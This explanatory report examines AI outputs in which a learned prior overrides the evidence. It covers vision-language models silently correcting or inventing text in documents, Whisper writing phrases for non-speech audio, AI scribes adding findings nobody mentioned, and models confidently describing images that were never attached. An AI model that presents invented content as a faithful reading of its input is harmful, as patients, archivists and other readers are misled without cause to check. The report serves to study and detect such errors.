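# When to flag AI outputs in which a learned prior has dominated the observed evidence

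## What it means for a prior to override the evidence

Many AI systems report on something they receive, such as a scanned page, a recording or a photograph. Their output depends partly on that input, which is the evidence, and partly on a prior, which is what the model expects before it processes the input. The prior comes from training data and from the surrounding text. The evidence and the prior usually agree when a page is clean, so there is no need to distinguish them, but when a page is smudged, the prior alone may determine the output. An output is prior-dominated when the prior determined its content because the evidence was absent, weak or outweighed.

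A prior-dominated output may well be correct, but it looks like an ordinary reading of the evidence, so a person who relies on it has no particular reason to check it. A flag here is a mark on all or part of an output to show that the evidence does not settle it. Deciding where to put flags requires some idea of how prior expectations get into the output.

### How a model writes text

The clearest examples come from vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model produces text.

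It produces the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the user's instruction and everything it has written so far. The software picks a token, often simply the most probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Leaving the instruction out of the notation, the probability of a whole transcription is a product:

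P(text | image) = P(t₁ | image) × P(t₂ | image, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) × …

The probabilities at each step add up to one, so some token is always the most probable, even where the ink is gone. The model writes "[illegible]" only if that mark is more probable than a word. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on microfilm scans from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They told the models that accepted free-form instructions to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]". For one region with no recoverable text, most of the models they compared wrote plausible words anyway. The words differed between models, which is good evidence that they did not come from the image.

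Each token also becomes context for the next. If a model has written "10" where the digit was unclear, it can easily continue with "mg once daily", and nothing later in the sentence shows that the "10" was a guess. The language model can produce fluent text even when the image contributed nothing.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares vision-language models (VLMs) with two traditional engines for optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of an image of text into text. Unlike the VLMs, the traditional engines recognise a sequence of characters from the image without generating text from their own earlier output. They make many mistakes, but on Ancient Greek and Arabic books their wrong words were less often real words than the VLMs' were, which makes their errors easier for a proofreader to notice.

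### Bayes' rule and a prescription

Bayes' rule states how a prior and a piece of evidence ought to combine. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out the relation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one reading than under another. The posterior is the probability of a reading after combining the prior with the evidence.

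In an invented example, doctors prescribe a certain drug at 10 mg in 95% of cases and at 40 mg in the other 5%. A model transcribes a handwritten prescription for it, and the only doubt is whether the first digit is a 1 or a 4. The prior odds for "10" are 19 to 1. The table gives the result for four pages, and the last column shows what the result would be for the same page if doctors prescribed both doses equally often.

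| Case | First digit on the page | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Output | With an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unreadable | 1 | 19 to 1 for "10" | "10" at 95% | No preference |
| B | Faint, more like a 4 | 5 to 1 for "40" | 19 to 5 for "10" | "10" at 79% | "40" at 83% |
| C | Clear 4 | 200 to 1 for "40" | 200 to 19 for "40" | "40" at 91% | "40" at 99.5% |
| D | Clear 1 | 200 to 1 for "10" | 3,800 to 1 for "10" | "10" at 99.97% | "10" at 99.5% |

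Cases A and B are prior-dominated. In Case A the digit is unreadable, so the output only restates the prior. In Case B the page favors 40 by a likelihood ratio of 5, but the prior odds against 40 are 19 to 1, so any ratio below 19 would have left the output the same. The last column gives a rough test, which is that an output is prior-dominated if an even prior would have changed it or left it undecided.

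A pharmacist would receive "10 mg" in both Case A and Case D, but it is a reading of the prescription only in Case D, where the 1 is clear. The digit in Case A is unreadable, so the output there relies on statistics about other patients.

The Case B output is still rational if the prior of 19 to 1 and the likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 are both right, because "10" is then the better bet. But the reader of a transcription usually wants to know what the prescriber wrote on this page, and may not know that the output is a bet.

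Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* points out, makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A total above zero means "10" is more likely. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes +2.94, the faint digit of Case B −1.61, and the clear 4 of Case C −5.30.

### How closely real models follow the rule

No part of a VLM explicitly runs Bayes' rule. Whether its outputs behave as though it did is an empirical question, and the answer so far is "approximately". Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four VLMs 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a text passage that supported another. They blurred the image by degrees and replaced a growing share of the passage with random words. For each question they measured the model's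 preference between the two answers with no source, with each source alone and with both together, and then fitted a sum:

log-odds = prior log-odds + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The formula's weights were fitted on inputs with at most one degraded source, then tested on new questions with both sources degraded. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. Bayes' rule requires both weights to equal one if the two sources are independent given the answer. Setting them to one worsened the fit by 0.14 to 0.32 on a measure whose maximum is 1. The models therefore add up evidence much as the rule prescribes, but give some of it too much or too little weight. Blurring the image moved preferences away from the image's answer, and with scanned documents the mildest blur flipped one model's average preference.

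The weights can change how the model reads the prescription. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives image evidence half its proper weight. The clear 4 of Case C then contributes −2.65 instead of −5.30, the total is +0.29, and the model outputs "10" at 57%, misreading a legible 4 as a 1. Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs replaced personal names and countries with others, mostly in legible parts of the page. Similar underweighting may explain this. Poor image quality often causes prior-dominated output, but a prior can also dominate when the image is clear.

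Barua and colleagues varied the evidence but did not systematically vary the prior. An experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) comes closer to testing image against expectation directly. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana made purple, and asked six models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". On clean images, naming the object lowered the probability of the displayed colour by 4 to 9 percentage points, though models still reported that colour on 64 to 79% of them. The researchers then removed the colour from the photographs in steps. In five of the six models, the relative effect of the name grew from 6–12% on clean images to 10–36% at the fourth step. A numerical prediction built from each model's own prior and likelihood failed a calibration check, so the experiment supports the direction of the Bayesian account's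 predictions but not their exact values.

### Kinds of error

If degraded print makes an "e" look like a "c" and the system writes "c", it has made a recognition error by following misleading visual evidence. Gardella and colleagues distinguish this from the case where a system writes a plausible word that has no visual support.

In a silent correction, a model replaces the text on the page with what the text should have been. Lee and colleagues give the example of the typo "prbolem", which a VLM will often return as "problem". They deliberately altered words and printed them at full legibility, so the models always had enough evidence to copy the text exactly. When the two traditional OCR engines made errors on words with scrambled letters, they never restored the original word, while most of the VLMs did so in a substantial share of their errors. One VLM, Gemini-3-Flash, also never restored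 the original word, so having a language model inside the system does not make silent correction inevitable.

A prior's corrections can also be wrong. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, showed scrambled words to DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built for reading documents. It returned "ayreadl" as "already", which at least restores the intended word, but it returned "eepetadr", a scrambling of "repeated", as "expected". Given strings of random letters, it produced syllable-like nonsense that didn't match the page.

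An invention is content that nothing in the evidence supports. Examples include the words produced for the unreadable Uruguayan microfilm and the extra names that Gardella and colleagues found in VLM transcriptions of name lists. Some of these names appeared in transcriptions of clearly legible pages.

A model can also describe an input that nobody supplied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false detail to a task it has otherwise understood. Here, the premise that an image exists is false, so the model should say that there is no image rather than express doubt about one detail, as it would for an unreadable digit.

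Lee and colleagues also distinguish filling a gap in the evidence from overriding evidence that is there. A person can look at the page to check what legible text says and whether the model has overridden it, but if the model has filled a gap, the page will only confirm that the gap exists.

How an error looks is a poor guide to its cause. Karamolegkou and colleagues checked, on Greek pages, whether models rely less on the image when they substitute a fluent but wrong word than when they get one or two letters wrong. One model did, another relied on it more, and the result for a third was unclear.

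The standard accuracy measures do not separate these errors at all. Word error rate (WER) counts the edits needed to turn a transcription into the true text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the true text

Character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. On a 600-word page, a harmless misspelling and a "10" in place of "40" each count as one substitution and add about 0.17 percentage points to the word error rate (WER). A system can therefore have an excellent score and still change doses, names and dates.

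### Why priors are worth having

Good systems also have priors. On the Uruguayan documents, the best VLM had a median WER of 5%, against 22% for the best traditional engine, and Gardella and colleagues credit linguistic context with recovering degraded text that conventional systems fail to read. Part of that gap may come from better vision rather than the prior. The medians also obscure the VLM's occasional severe failures, which raised its mean CER to 11.2%, slightly worse than the 10.2% of one traditional engine.

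A cleaner demonstration comes from Karamolegkou and colleagues, who gave finished transcriptions to a language model that never saw the page image and asked it for corrections. Any improvement had to come from the model's expectations and the existing text. Four of seven systems improved on Greek, but six of seven got worse on Arabic. Whether the prior helped or did damage depended on whether the corrector's expectations suited the material.

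Some technologies rely heavily on a prior by design. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites brain implants that decode attempted speech at 62 words per minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, using a language model as a prior to help choose among candidate words. Without the prior, such a device would be much less useful to its owner. It is reasonable to expect a system that uses a prior to show which parts of its output depend on it.

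### Why confidence does not reveal the difference

Flagging outputs to which the model assigns a low probability would catch only some cases, such as the faint digit of Case B at 79%. The model assigns 95% to its guess at the unreadable digit of Case A, but only 91% to its correct reading of the clear 4 in Case C. A rule that sent everything below 93% to a human would therefore miss Case A and flag Case C unnecessarily.

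A posterior probability alone does not show how much the prior and the evidence each contributed. A posterior of 95% can come from prior odds of 19 to 1 and no evidence, or from even prior odds and evidence that favors the claim 19 to 1.

Better calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out correct, does not help either. For example, 1,000 prescriptions might have an unreadable first digit, with 950 for 10 mg and 50 for 40 mg. A model that writes "10" on all of them at 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it records the wrong dose for all 50 patients on 40 mg. Its confidence does not show that the errors all fall on this group, or how much they could harm those patients.

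The wording of the output also reveals little about whether a prior has overridden the evidence. Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of absent images contained no sign of uncertainty and, in isolation, could not be distinguished from descriptions of real ones. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether a VLM's internal probabilities vary with its fabrications in a way that software could use.

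Telling the unreadable digit from the clear 1 requires a second measurement of what the model would have written without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the same reasoning. The output doesn't directly show whether the model guessed when an image was present, so the paper infers this by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. In Case A, the probability of "10" stays at 95% when the image is removed. In Case D, it falls from 99.97% to 95%, which is a small change in probability but a roughly 200-fold change in the odds. Image gain quantifies this kind of comparison by measuring, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a piece of output is with the image than without it.

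## Documents and handwriting: when models rewrite or invent text

When a model transcribes a document, its learned prior can fill in text that is missing or illegible, or override text that is clear. Researchers study overriding by printing misspelled words in crisp type, and filling in by using damaged pages or restricting how much of the image reaches the language model.

### Clear words that models change

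Lee and colleagues at Amazon first tested overruling on 1,706 documents, 891 of them scientific papers and the rest from the code-sharing site GitHub. They altered some of the longer words by swapping in look-alike letters ("stsnbard" for "standard"), shuffling the inner letters ("sdanartd") or replacing every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"). They then turned the text into page images and had seven systems transcribe them. Because they had made the alterations, they knew exactly what a faithful transcription should contain.

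One of their scores was word F1, which combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of the page's words that the output contains. Look-alike letters in the scientific papers lowered F1 by 12.4 points for Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general-purpose VLM, and by 0.2 points for Tesseract, a traditional OCR engine. The researchers had altered about one word in eight, so Qwen probably got a large share of the altered words wrong.

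When Qwen got a look-alike word wrong, it returned the original word 80% of the time. The prior may not explain all of these cases, since misreading a look-alike letter can restore a word by accident, and 15% of Tesseract's errors also matched the original. Shuffled letters give a cleaner test because such accidents are much less likely. Tesseract never restored a shuffled word in the scientific papers, while Qwen did so in 69% of its errors. With random letters, Qwen's rate fell below 1%, presumably because the page no longer contained any clue to the original word.

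These percentages are shares of the errors, not of the altered words. GLM-OCR, a VLM specialised for documents, restored the original word in 66% of its errors on look-alike words, but its F1 fell only 1.6 points because it made few errors.

Lee and colleagues followed this with FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, in which they altered about 5% of the characters. The table shows how seven of the 15 systems they tested performed on English pages with shuffled letters.

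| System | Type | WER on unaltered pages | Rise in WER on altered pages | Share of errors on altered words that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.34% | 0.13 points | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.31% | 0.17 points | 0% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Document VLM | 0.14% | 1.40 points | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 0.40% | 1.94 points | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 0.22% | 2.29 points | 27% |
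| olmOCR-2-7B | Document VLM | 0.25% | 3.42 points | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 1.38% | 6.90 points | 46% |

Accuracy on clean pages was a poor predictor of faithfulness. LightOnOCR had the lowest error rate of all 15 systems on unaltered English pages, yet in more than half of its errors on altered words, it restored the original word. Larger models were not reliably more faithful either. In the Qwen3-VL family, the largest model tested lost more accuracy on altered pages than the smallest did.

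Outright rewriting was rare in this benchmark. olmOCR got about 5% of the shuffled words wrong and restored the original in 59% of those cases, or roughly 3% of all shuffled words. Errors also spread to unaltered words, which was a larger problem. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on those words rose from 0.4% to 2.9%. On an average page, that works out to about 16 errors in unaltered words and only 2 in altered ones, so a proofreader who checked only the odd-looking words would miss most of the errors.

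The researchers also told two models to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared and to correct nothing. The instruction reduced the rise in WER by roughly 30 to 50%. It also made the models slightly worse on clean pages, where one model's WER rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

A test on 150 real compliance documents measured how well systems extracted Amazon's product codes, which are ten-character strings with no meaning. VLMs that extracted the codes directly from page images reached a median F1 of 69%, compared with 94% when an OCR system first transcribed the page and a separate language model then found the codes. This comparison favors the two-step method because the separate model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the VLMs were small and had to do both jobs. Still, across 12 systems, those that lost more accuracy on random letters in FaithC4 tended to do worse on the real codes (rank correlation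 −0.76).

Models also rewrite clear text in photographs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of signs to change "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa". The models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

### What happens inside a model that rewrites

One possible explanation is that the model does not detect the odd spelling. Lee and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-VL-4B by highlighting one word per page in yellow and asking the model to read it. They measured the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next step. They also compared its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for the altered and unaltered versions of the word.

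At several early and late layers, the model put more attention on an altered word than on the same word intact. It still restored the original in 4.9% of cases with shuffled letters. Nearly all of these restorations occurred when the final-layer activations for the altered word stayed close to those for the original. Shuffling disturbed short words less, and the model restored 8 to 10% of words with four to six letters but none with eight or more.

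A map of the model's attention would have been a weak basis for a flag in this experiment. Attention was slightly lower in the quarter of shuffled words that contained 19 of the 20 rewrites, but the model did not rewrite most of the words in that quarter. Liu and colleagues found a strong link between attention and errors, with layers that had more attention on the text less inclined toward the wrong word. But a flag has to distinguish one word from another, and they compared layers. Lee and colleagues did compare words, but only in a single small model, so their result may not hold elsewhere.

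In about 4% of cases, the model gave an unrelated word from the same page, such as "innovation" when the highlighted word was an altered "Leonardo". Lee and colleagues attribute these answers to the alteration. However, the model also gave wrong answers for 2.8% of unaltered words, so it may often have failed to find the highlighted word.

### Legible pages that reach the model as weak evidence

A page that is clear to a person can still give the language model weak evidence, because the vision encoder may pass on too little of it. DeepSeek-OCR compresses each page into a small number of visual tokens, the units in which the language model receives the image. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* tested how much the model then relies on its prior. The researchers reprinted the text of 112 English pages in several versions, including one with key words replaced by absurd ones, such as "breadboxed"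 for "published", and another with every word replaced by random letters.

| System | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny mode (fewest visual tokens) | 88% | 77% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small mode | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base mode (most visual tokens of the three) | 98% | 97% | 62% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 (traditional OCR) | 94% | Not tested | 90% |

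Removing all linguistic support cut DeepSeek-OCR's precision in Tiny mode from 88% to 20%. The drop was smaller when the model used more visual tokens. Random letters are probably harder for any system, but that explains little of the drop, since PaddleOCR-v5 lost only five points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger general-purpose VLM, also fell, from 99% to 57%.

The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". Suppose the image lets a model identify three letters in four. If the score counts whole words, the model would get only 18% of random six-letter strings right (0.75⁶), but in ordinary English the context would usually determine the missing letters. So a model could score 20% on random letters even if the image supplied much of the information it uses to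 read normal text. The low score does mean the image does little to prevent errors when a word is unexpected. In one example, the model turned "Squeaker" into "Square".

The researchers then put longer and longer stories into a single image. At 2,500 tokens in Base mode, the model transcribed the opening of one story almost perfectly but changed "Lin Mian" to "Lin Man" and "Xingfu Road" to "Yingxiu Road". At 3,000 tokens the output began with a sentence about the growth of the Internet, and at 3,500 it was repeating itself. The changed names are more dangerous than the repetition, which anyone would notice, because the text around them is almost all correct.

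Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, built a dataset called GlitchText to study cases where VLMs output familiar text instead of transcribing the page. They found that the models relied less on the image as their output grew longer. A plausible reason is that the text already written becomes a larger part of the context for each new token. Their remedy, which requires no retraining, adds noise to the model's position information and shifts attention back to important parts of the image when it detects an overconfident linguistic prior. This reduced CER by 12%.

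Giving the model one line at a time instead of a whole page can increase errors. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) compared the two methods on 18th-century Russian books. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a character error rate of 3.4% with whole pages and 9.4% with single lines, while Claude 3.7 did better with single lines, at 5.6% against 7.3%. Context can mislead a model, but it also resolves real ambiguities, and which effect is larger depends on the model.

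### Letters from the wrong century

Levchenko tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from 428 books. Several models made the text look older than it was, although she had expected them to modernise the spelling because their priors were built mostly on modern text. They inserted letters such as the Slavonic omega, which Peter the Great's reforms had removed from this kind of print. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files, while Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5 rarely did.

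She attributes this to training data that mix medieval, pre-revolutionary and modern Russian without marking the period. Rare letters then become associated with old text in general, so a page that looks old makes them more probable. The prompt may also have encouraged archaic letters, because it asked the models to preserve "the original Old Russian orthography". A longer prompt in Russian that gave the period and named letters that should not appear lowered CER by up to 2 percentage points in several models.

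These insertions are hard to catch because they make a transcription look more authentic. A reader who knows that models tend to modernise could take an archaic letter as a sign that the model copied the page faithfully.

### Damaged microfilm

The best evidence of gap-filling on real documents comes from Gardella and colleagues. They used 175 pages from the Uruguayan archive, which holds more than 3 million pages, mostly typewritten reports. The microfilm scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the best traditional engine, and it also had the lower median word error rate.

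Yet these same VLMs wrote words where the text was unreadable and added names to lists. When they replaced a name in legible text, they tended to use another of the same kind, such as a different person or country. An automatic check that a field contains a country name would therefore not detect the error.

The models' corrections were also inconsistent. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", so a user cannot undo the corrections with a simple rule. Another model, Surya, often transcribed unclear Spanish words as English ones. Gardella and colleagues suggest that Surya has a stronger prior toward English.

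The researchers described the invented text but did not count how often it occurred, so the study gives no rate. The archive's privacy requirements limited them to open models that could run locally, so they did not test the large commercial models.

### Handwriting without invented passages

In *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, a post on the blog Generative History, the historian Mark Humphries reports a very different result. He and Lianne Leddy gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 handwritten English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries, about 10,000 words, and ran the whole set ten times. The word error rate was 4.4%, or 1.3% ignoring differences in punctuation and capitals. They found no text that the model had invented.

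The prior still caused most of the errors. Humphries classified 61% of them as replacing what was on the page with something more probable, mainly standard spelling, punctuation and capitals. Names and numbers, which are harder to predict, accounted for 6%.

In a 2026 follow-up, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, Humphries counted 139 errors in 10,060 words, again leaving out punctuation and capitals. Comparing the text with two other models' transcriptions located most of the errors, but all three models made the remaining 33. About a third of these were corrections of unusual spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Another third included page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the differences were often a matter of notation, such as "pow[er]", "pow" or "[illegible]". The brackets in "pow[er]" show which letters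 are a guess, whereas nothing marked the invented words in the Uruguayan transcriptions.

Humphries concludes that models no longer invent sentences or paragraphs, or do so at most once in 10,000 words. His sample supports a weaker claim. Inventions probably cluster on difficult pages, so the number of pages matters more than the number of words, and repeated runs on the same 50 pages add little. If a model invented text on 6% of such pages, a sample of 50 would still contain no inventions about 5% of the time, so the test cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. One reader of the first post reported that Gemini had skipped lines and substituted words in their own documents.

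The two projects also define the problem differently. For Gardella and colleagues, an invention is any plausible word that the image contradicts or does not support. Humphries treats "these" in place of "those" as a spelling error. But words produced for a region with no readable text would be inventions under either definition, so the definitions do not fully explain the disagreement.

### Legibility, language and model

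The Uruguayan pages and the English manuscripts differ in legibility, language and the models used to read them, so comparing the two projects cannot separate the effects of these factors. Other experiments can help because they vary one factor and hold the rest roughly constant.

The choice of model matters. On the same English pages in FaithC4, shuffled letters raised Gemini-3-Flash's WER by 0.13 points and InternVL3.5-4B's by 6.90. In Humphries's tests, WER on his strict measure was 4.4% for Gemini, 9.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.5% for the OpenAI model. His finding of no inventions should not be extended to whichever model an archive uses.

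Language matters even for a strong model. Gemini-3-Flash lost an average of 0.12 points on altered English pages and 1.61 on altered Korean pages, although Lee and colleagues altered a similar share of characters in both. One reader of Humphries's blog found that no other model could match Gemini on Polish handwriting. Another got excellent results with clear handwriting in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and suspected that how hard the handwriting is to read matters more than the language.

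Legibility probably explains most of the difference in outright invention. When a region has no recoverable text, the model can only rely on its prior or say that it cannot read the region. Humphries's documents had some damage, but people could read enough of them to establish a nearly complete true text. The DeepSeek-OCR experiment supports this explanation, since the same model relied more on its prior when it received fewer visual tokens. But legibility cannot explain the swapped countries and extra names on clear Uruguayan pages. In those cases the prior overruled legible text, and the difference between models in FaithC4 makes the choice of model a more likely cause.

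For a legible English manuscript and a model as good as Gemini 3 Pro, a reviewer should therefore expect small corrections more often than invented passages. The reviewer should not assume the same for damaged pages, less common languages or weaker models.

Two benchmarks from August 2026 indicate that difficult material remains a problem. *WildHandBench* (2026) tested 18 models on handwritten text, tables and formulas, and the best scored 71.85%. It treats errors driven by the prior as a separate category, alongside the usual recognition scores. *Ancient-Bench* (2026) covers 3,000 years of Chinese writing in 2,700 images. In a separate set of calligraphy, general-purpose VLMs produced fluent text that the image did not support, particularly where strokes touched or had unusual shapes. Some extra characters instead appeared because the software had cropped the image badly and included strokes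 from neighbouring characters, so the model was responding to real ink from another part of the text.

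## Silence, missing images and covered faces: output without evidence

When a recording contains no speech, or a question is about an image that nobody attached, anything specific in the output is invented. The output can only restate the prior, as with the unreadable digit on the prescription. These cases are easier to judge than a damaged page, where people can disagree about how much of a word was legible and therefore about whether a model invented it. A masked face is slightly different because the photograph still shows the eyes and forehead.

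### Speech recognition without speech

Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI, writes text much as a VLM transcribes a page, but from up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. If the recording contains only rain, the correct output is no text.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, generated noise and silence. They had removed all clips whose tags suggested speech, singing or music. Whisper still wrote words or numbers for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. A credit to the Amara.org subtitling community appeared hundreds of times. The researchers attribute such phrases largely to the video transcriptions in Whisper's training data.

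They also cut or extended 200 of the clips to set lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the 30-second versions. When it wrote text, the words matched its output for the original clip in at most 31% of cases, so the sound alone did not determine the text. The sound did influence some outputs, since animal recordings often produced words such as "woof".

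Two papers from September 2026 report very different hallucination rates for the same Whisper model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested it on 1,810 clips without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) used three public sound collections and kept Whisper's default filter, which discards the text when the model estimates the probability of no speech to be above 0.6.

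| Test of Whisper large-v3 | Audio | Clips | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Everyday sounds, noise and silence | 301,317 | 40.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 800 | 44.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 8,732 | 76.1% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Varied sounds (FSD50K) | 8,621 | 21.4% |
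| Zolkepli | Room tone | 42 | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 600 | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Varied sounds (FSD50K) | 1,168 | 89.9% |

Both papers took clips from FSD50K, but Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report 21% and Zolkepli reports 90%. Zolkepli counted only outputs that contained words, and counting a lone full stop would raise his figure to 100%. Different software settings, including the filter, probably explain much of the gap. This matters for deployment because, as Zolkepli points out, the popular serving program vLLM does not offer the filter. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the two papers used different subsets of FSD50K, and because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the same 21.35% for Whisper's small model, which may be a copying error.

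A model can also do well on these tests by writing less, even if it omits real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the FSD50K clips, but it recovered 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the base model. It wrote nothing for 58% of the clips of repeated speech.

Most recordings that people transcribe contain speech, so in practice the danger is in the pauses. In an early study, published in 2024 and summarised by Zolkepli, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example by describing violence or implying a false authority. Inventions were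 more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

An experiment by Barański and colleagues supports the link with pauses. They took 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it or both. They detected faults in 0.3% of the transcriptions with one-second additions and in 44.5% of those with 30-second additions. Most of these faults were text repeated over and over, which a reader would notice more easily than a false sentence.

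The choice of test recordings can hide the problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for obvious failures, such as words transcribed where a separate detector found no speech. He found them in 54.7% of the YouTube clips in AudioSet, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos. GigaSpeech's recordings had been cut down to the speech, which removed most of the audio that causes the failure.

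### Clinical notes on things nobody said

A recording can be full of speech and still contain no evidence on a particular point. This happens constantly with AI scribes, which record medical consultations and write structured notes.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province's procurement agency tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals evaluated the notes. Nine of the 20 systems fabricated information. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and others stated "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's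 mental health in at least one test.

The audit does not show which of these errors came from priors. A scribe may record the wrong drug because it misheard the name, an ordinary recognition error, or because it replaced an unusual name with a common one. Leaving out a mental-health problem need not involve a prior. "No masses found" is the most suspicious example, since it is a stock phrase in clinical notes and nothing in the recording supported it. To find the cause of each error, an auditor would need the intermediate transcript as well as the recording and the finished note.

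The figures also count systems that made at least one error, so they are not error rates. They may make the systems look more accurate than they are, because the vendors produced the notes offline. Each vendor signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times. The agency set no minimum score for accuracy, which made up only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario.

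A doctor who reads the note straight after the consultation may remember that nobody mentioned masses, but a colleague who opens the file a year later cannot know this and will probably assume that the doctor checked for them.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

In a test called Phantom-0, leading models confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to the models without images. Another model, GPT-5, judged the replies. A reply counted as an invention unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

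The models invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it produced a reminder to check the milk's expiration date. The same model invented no text in Humphries's test on historical handwriting, so a good record on legible pages does not show what a model will do when the page is missing. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

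The researchers then added the kind of instruction common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." It raised the rate of invention to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction was meant to keep the models close to the evidence, but it also implied that the data contained visual evidence.

Models detected missing images more often in consumer apps than through the APIs that businesses use, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of this advantage. A developer who tries a model in its app may therefore misjudge how it will behave in an automated system, especially if the system's prompt lists an attachment that failed to upload.

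To see which diagnoses the prior favors, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of absent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This may be because the medical images people publish and discuss mostly show disease, so the model's prior does not match how common each illness is among patients. The researchers may also have influenced the results by stating that there was one attachment and asking for a final diagnosis. A model can also make the opposite error, as when GPT-5 reported "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" on a chest X-ray that did not exist, which could falsely reassure a patient.

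Even a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used an image. In one study, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six visual question benchmarks without the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. It beat both the leading models and human radiologists on unseen questions by relying on patterns in the questions.

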